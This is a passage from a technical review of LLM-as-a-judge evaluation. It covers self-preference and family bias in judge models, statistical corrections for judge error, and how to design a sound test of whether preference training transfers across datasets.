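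Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had earlier used the same three LLMs as a reference panel. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave those answers. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, below the panel's 54.5%, so it showed no self-preference by this measure. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded the panel by 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B by 41.7. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models are less biased, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favour their own answers more when those answers are wrong. Both can be true, because the first result covers all answers and the second only the wrong ones, which stronger models produce less often.

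Another way to hold quality constant is to have several judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models and 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed the bias, but its size varied greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the difference was 0.3 positions.

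The judges are hard to compare on this measure because the higher the others rank a model's answers, the less bias that model can show. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 positions is nearly the largest it could have shown. Disagreeing with the other judges also doesn't prove that a judge is wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not completed the physician review that would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other seven judges were closer to expert opinion.

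Judges differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of these pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%.

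Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline, which is how often the judge consistently picks a given answer when other models wrote both. Their definition counts each such pair in both directions, so the baseline is half the share of consistent verdicts. It therefore corrects only for answer order, although they say it also removes general preferences for length or style. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The effect on a win rate is the same whether the cause is length or self-preference, but a length correction would help only if the cause were length.

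### Favour towards relatives

Self-preference is mostly a concern when the judge also wrote the comparison answers. Developers more often use a judge that is related to one of the models being compared. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this second case with four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge saw its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own family by comparing how much support the same answers got from different judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers added human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons as a control for quality. They also show that comparing a judge's support for its own family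 with its support for the others is misleading, because the difference partly reflects the quality of the answers. That difference was 16.0 points for Qwen, whose answers were the best of the four, and −0.4 for Yi, whose answers were the worst.

The predictability of the text to the judge may explain much of this. A judge assigns a probability to each word of an answer, and the average word in a related model's answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer. Including this probability in the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The same mechanism could produce leakage even when a judge doesn't recognise its student's text, since SFT on a judge's answers should make the student's text more predictable to that judge. Llama-3.3-70B's parameters are public, so researchers could test this on the students in Li and colleagues' experiment.

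Evidence from other models and tasks is mixed. In *Play Favorites*, GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests judges on records of AI agents at work, found no systematic self-preference in the three judges it checked. The agents had not worked on the same tasks, however, so differences in difficulty could have hidden a bias.

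Judges can also favour text written by models over text written by people. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama judges were initially strongly biased against human-written summaries, and fine-tuning on human-written data removed the bias completely in the smaller one. A similar bias in GPT-5-nano would have inflated the win rates against human references in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, whichever dataset they used for training.

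### Attempts to reduce the bias

Hiding the models' names barely changes judges' self-preference, because judges respond to the text of the answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by only 0.09 positions.

Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers that humans had judged, using GPT-4 as the judge and older models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, as its students. Their measure, error bias, is the rate at which the judge chose the student when humans preferred the other model, minus the rate at which it chose the other model when humans preferred the student.

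| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different contexts | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, the method that worked, estimates the judge's bias on a held-out set of similar comparisons and adjusts the verdict to correct for it. A developer therefore needs suitable held-out comparisons for each kind of prompt, which takes more work than changing the instructions. It is also unclear which bias the method reduced. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, but according to an appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the test would mix leakage with self-preference.

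Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects on self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers, and that longer reasoning helped more. With Roytburg and colleagues' correction for difficult questions, reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This cut the bias of the most affected judges by 31.5% on average. But Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when evaluating each criterion separately, so reducing bias this way may not make verdicts more accurate.

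Training can also make judges more alike. After Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the models' self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points respectively, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for their makers' instruction-tuned versions. The models may have become fairer judges, or their answers may have become so similar that each model had less basis for preferring its own.

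Using an unrelated judge is simpler, though one judge may not be unrelated to every model in a study. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores to select training pairs for one of its baselines, but had GLM-4-Plus and Qwen3-32B judge the results, which avoided using GPT-4 for both. However, Qwen3-32B also judged versions of Qwen3-8B, from its own family. Any family preference should largely cancel out when both answers come from versions of the same model, but not when a Qwen model is compared with a Llama model.

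## Can judge bias create or hide a difference between datasets?

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still correctly show which of two datasets a model does better on, if it makes the same kinds of error on both. If its errors differ between the datasets, they can create a false transfer gap or hide a real one.

### When errors cancel

Suppose that the correct verdict is the one people would give. Let $w$ be the true win rate, $a$ the judge's accuracy on real wins (the share of them that it recognises) and $b$ its accuracy on real losses. The judge reports a win when it recognises a real win or mistakes a real loss for one, so the observed win rate is

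$$p = a\,w + (1-b)(1-w)$$

Solving for the true win rate gives

$$w = \frac{p + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. The table applies the first formula to four invented cases.

| Case | True win rate | Accuracy on wins | Accuracy on losses | Observed win rate |
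|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 56% |

If cases 1 and 2 are two datasets, the judge creates a 15-point difference between equal win rates. The correction removes this difference, since (0.65 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.5. In cases 3 and 4, the judge hides a real 10-point difference.

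If neither of the judge's accuracies, $a$ and $b$, changes between the two datasets, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $a + b - 1$. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If both accuracies are 0.8, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6 points in the same direction. The same formula applies when comparing two models on one dataset, provided the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

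### Accuracies change with the model and the subject

The human study in the DPO paper gives some idea of how much accuracies vary. Its win rates and agreement rates are enough to calculate GPT-4's accuracies with the simple prompt, if people's verdicts are treated as correct.

| Summaries from | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 | Accuracy on wins | Accuracy on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
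| SFT | 43% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| PPO, random sampling | 17% | 13% | 0.47 | 0.94 |

The samples are small, but GPT-4 was clearly more likely to call a loss a win when the summary came from the DPO model. All three sets of summaries were of Reddit posts, so accuracies can vary this much even within one dataset.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the subject mattered too. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with an answer key. Two judges marked each answer right or wrong. These are scores for single answers instead of win rates, but the same formula applies. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

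| Subject | True lead | Lead according to Mistral Large | Lead according to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |

Gemma did relatively better in biology than in maths, but both judges' marks showed the opposite. In biology, the judges also ranked the wrong model higher. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so its marks for Gemma were little better than guesses. Fiedler chose biology as an especially bad case, and the results in other subjects were more mixed.

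Judge error also varies when it is measured against preference votes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had already voted on. Each comparison set Claude Opus 4 against one of three other models. GPT-5.2's win rate for Claude was close to the visitors' when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the opponent was Qwen3-235B, both judges' win rates were so far off that their 90% confidence intervals never contained the visitors' win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

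Nobody has published GPT-5-nano's accuracies, $a$ and $b$, on the summaries in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, but the win rates put limits on them. If a judge is better than guessing, the observed win rate must lie between $1-b$ and $a$. GPT-5-nano gave Llama a win rate of 95.8% on Reddit after DPO on pseudo-labelled news, and gave the untuned model 16.0% on news. If the same accuracies applied to both results, $a$ would be at least 0.96 and $b$ at least 0.84, so the judge would agree with people at least 84% of the time. On forum answers, it agreed with individual volunteers only 62% to 80% of the time. Summaries may be easier to judge, but it seems more likely that the accuracies changed with the model or the dataset.

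### Cooking answers under two judges

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that their standard judge, GPT-5-nano, was missing a transfer failure. Llama models trained on the engineering forum tended to answer cooking questions as an engineer would. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained that the vegetables soak up fat that would otherwise run off the pan, make smoke and perhaps start a fire. The judge accepted such answers as helpful.

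The researchers therefore had the judge score the answers again, with new instructions to consider whether an answer suited a professional cook and avoided engineering jargon, as well as whether it was helpful. The table shows Llama's win rates on the cooking forum.

| SFT data | DPO data | Standard judge | Cooking judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | None | 60.1 | 57.1 | −3.0 |
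| Engineering | Engineering | 61.5 | 57.6 | −3.8 |
| Engineering and cooking | None | 60.7 | 60.2 | −0.4 |
| Engineering and cooking | Engineering | 58.8 | 60.9 | +2.1 |
| Cooking | None | 64.9 | 61.5 | −3.5 |
| Cooking | Engineering | 64.7 | 61.9 | −2.8 |
| Pseudo-labelled cooking | None | 76.0 | 77.6 | +1.6 |
| Pseudo-labelled cooking | Pseudo-labelled cooking | 75.5 | 79.0 | +3.5 |

The judge's new instructions changed which training looked better. Under the standard judge, the DPO model trained only on engineering data was 2.7 points ahead of the one whose SFT data also included cooking answers. Under the cooking judge, it was 3.3 points behind. DPO on pseudo-labelled data also went from slightly behind SFT to slightly ahead.

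Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tiny transfer gaps between the two forums partly reflect a judge that failed to detect the mismatch. The size of the drop for the engineering models supports this, since using the cooking judge's score would widen the gap for the engineering-trained DPO model from −0.7 to 3.1 points. However, a fair comparison would also need a judge with special instructions for engineering.

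However, the model that went through SFT on real cooking answers lost 3.5 points, about as much as the engineering models, which an engineering style can't easily explain. The new instructions asked for a professional persona, and people on a cooking forum often write casually, so the judge may have been rewarding polish. This would also explain why the pseudo-labelled models gained, since they learned from a larger model's tidy answers. The volunteers who checked the standard judge needed no cooking expertise and only had to say which answer was more helpful, so their verdicts can't show which set of instructions was better. A few cooks could compare the answers to find out.

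### Summaries written to a template

The pseudo-labelled news summaries had a different problem. After DPO on them, Llama followed the same pattern when summarising articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football. Each summary began with "The article discusses", went on to what the author described or argued, and often ended with what the article recommended. The DPO model trained on Reddit gave the same three articles different openings and tones.

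Exact matching found this template in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries, compared with 0.2% of the human references and of the summaries from models trained on Reddit. The teacher model used it in 10.5% of its own summaries, so Llama had copied it at almost the same rate. The pseudo-labelled model still won 78.5% of its news comparisons.

The template can't explain most of that success. If the judge had counted every templated summary as a loss, the win rate would have fallen by at most about 10 points, to 68.5%, still well above the Reddit-trained model's 58.1%. Looser versions of the template may be more common, though, since the summaries also varied very little in meaning.

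An LLM judge or a person who sees only one article and two summaries at a time can't tell that the model has written many other summaries in the same form. Collecting more human labels therefore wouldn't reveal the repetition. To detect it, researchers have to compare a model's answers with one another, as Karouzos and colleagues did.

### Do rankings survive a change of judge?

Most tests of this question use general chat models, not copies of one model trained on different preference datasets. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models from Chatbot Arena, including GPT-4, Vicuna and Alpaca, by the share of human votes each won. They then compared this ranking with rankings based on LLM verdicts on the same pairs, using 100 random splits of the data. GPT-4.1 reproduced the full human order in 86% of splits, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

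Gemini's ranking of the six models had a rank correlation of 0.867 with the human ranking, which means it put only one pair in the wrong order. But the two closest models in the human ranking were almost 6 points apart, and preference datasets often differ by less than that.

Judges from different families can also have opposite biases. Soumik tested this by having five judges compare answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. A score of 1 means a judge always chose the longer version, and −1 means it always chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Llama and Claude could therefore rank two preference datasets differently if one makes a model wordier than the other does. Similarly, in the preference leakage experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the model trained on its own answers.

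A panel of judges can reduce the influence of any one judge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability together with the models' strengths and gives unreliable judges less weight. Its tests include UltraFeedback with a panel of 20 judges. But the method doesn't use human verdicts, so a bias shared by most of the panel could make the biased judges look reliable. Fiedler's two judges were wrong about biology in the same direction even though they came from different developers.

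Researchers could adapt the DSArena study to test directly whether the choice of judge changes which preference dataset comes first. Sun and colleagues fitted one ranking of competing systems to people's votes and another to each LLM judge's verdicts on the same pairs, then compared the rankings. The new test would instead rank copies of one model, each trained on a different preference dataset.

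### What a sample of human labels can correct

The correction formula needs the judge's two accuracies, which researchers can estimate by having people judge a random sample of the same comparisons. But dividing by $a + b - 1$ also magnifies any error in those estimates. In Lee and colleagues' ranking test, people's verdicts on 10% of the data improved Gemini's rate of reproducing the full human order from 0% to 37%, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 86% to 46%. GPT-4.1 was already accurate enough that the correction mostly added noise. With labels for 40% of the data, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the rate from 61% to 75%. (The uncorrected rate was lower here because less data remained for the ranking.)

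Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. It starts from the human win rate in the labelled sample, $\bar y$, and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat w = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{large}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $p_{\text{large}}$ is the win rate the judge gives the model on a large set without human labels, and $p_{\text{sample}}$ is the win rate it gives on the labelled sample. Suppose people give a model 52% on the sample, while the judge gives it 67% there and 65% on the large set. The sample seems to have been slightly easy for the model, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate drops to 52 + (65 − 67) = 50%. The tuned version chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a weak judge has less influence.

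The next table compares the methods for a true win rate of 50% and a judge with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. It assumes 1,000 comparisons judged only by the LLM and another 200 judged by both the LLM and people. The margins are 95% intervals, calculated from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, uncorrected | 65% | ±3.0 |
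| Inverted formula | 50% | ±12.7 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 50% | ±7.2 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 50% | ±6.1 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but it is wrong. The best correction is only slightly more precise than using the human labels alone, because this judge's 1,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 60 extra human labels. Even unlimited verdicts from this judge would reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most 27%. That limit would be 36% for a judge with both accuracies at 0.8, and 64% for one with both at 0.9.

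Savings with real judges have been similarly small. When Chen and colleagues used human votes for 10% of their Arena comparisons, the tuned method gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while the inverted formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. But that 10% was only 41 to 49 votes per pair of models. Those votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision in this test.

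Lee and colleagues also ask how accurate a judge must be for the inverted formula to beat human labels alone. At a true win rate of 50%, the judge would need an accuracy of at least about 0.85 on both wins and losses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so whether the formula helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

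### Borrowing labels from another dataset

Human labels are expensive, so researchers may want to label one dataset and use the results to correct the judge's win rate on the other. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula partly because it allows this when the judge's accuracies are the same on both datasets. Suppose the judge correctly identifies 90% of wins and 60% of losses on both, and the true win rate is 50% on the labelled dataset and 80% on the other. The judge would report 65% on the first, which is 15 points too high, and 80% on the second, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ would still subtract 15 points from the second and report 65%, whereas the inverted formula would correctly give 80%.

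This advantage disappears when the accuracies differ. In the first example of this section, correcting one dataset's observed 65% with the other's accuracies of 0.8 and 0.8 gives 75%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. The error is larger in the DPO paper's human study. Correcting GPT-4's 27% win rate for the SFT model with the accuracies from the DPO summaries gives about 10%, while the win rate from human judgments was 43%.

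Fiedler found the same failure in biology. Using one set of judge accuracies for both models changed Mistral Large's estimate of Gemma's lead from −12.7 points to −33.0. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model gave +14.9, which has the right sign but is 10 points too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could change a judge's accuracies between datasets, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately.

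If researchers know only roughly how accurate the judge is, they can still calculate a range for the true win rate. For example, if both accuracies lie between 0.7 and 0.9, an observed win rate of 65% could come from a true win rate anywhere between 58% and 92%. The model is therefore probably better than its comparison answers, but its true win rate on a second dataset with an observed rate of 60% might be no lower. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this idea into a statistical method that sets limits on the judge's error rates and estimates them together with the quantity of interest.

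### Tests with checkable answers

Tests with checkable answers, like those in *When Data is the Algorithm*, do not use a judge. This matters because Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence of improvement on those measures, though the judges may still be right about which answers people prefer.

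Benchmark scores can also mislead, since a test of school mathematics doesn't measure whether a news summary is good, so it helps to report them alongside judged win rates. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) plots length-controlled win rates against average accuracy on ten language-understanding tests, for DPO and two other methods. It follows each model over five passes through the training data at several values of beta. Such a plot shows whether a model's general abilities decline as its win rate rises.

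### A sound cross-dataset test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether DPO on Reddit summaries improves news summaries as much as Reddit ones. The simplest design compares the DPO model's summaries with those of the SFT model it started from, on both datasets. Comparing each model with human references would require four win rates rather than two, and a difference between the datasets could come from the references.

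People would judge a random sample of these comparisons from each dataset, without knowing which model wrote which summary. With the judge and sample sizes in the earlier table, the margin of error would be about 6 points for each dataset and 9 points for the difference between them. Reducing the margin for the difference to 5 points would take about 600 human labels and 3,000 LLM verdicts per dataset. Soumik's combined method cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, so the 6,000 LLM verdicts for both datasets would cost roughly $6 or $90. Most of the budget would therefore go to the 1,200 human labels.

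At least two judges from unrelated model families should score all the answers, and none of those families should have written or labelled the training data. The developer should report each judge's results separately, because an average could hide a disagreement about which dataset gained more. Each judge should see every pair of answers in both orders and receive the same instructions for both datasets. If the datasets need different instructions, as the cooking answers arguably did, the human labels should come from people who know the subject.

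Fiedler recommends stating whether and how the results are corrected, and reporting both of the judge's accuracies, with confidence intervals, for each model. For a transfer test, the developer should also report them for each dataset. If the accuracies are low or differ clearly, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.
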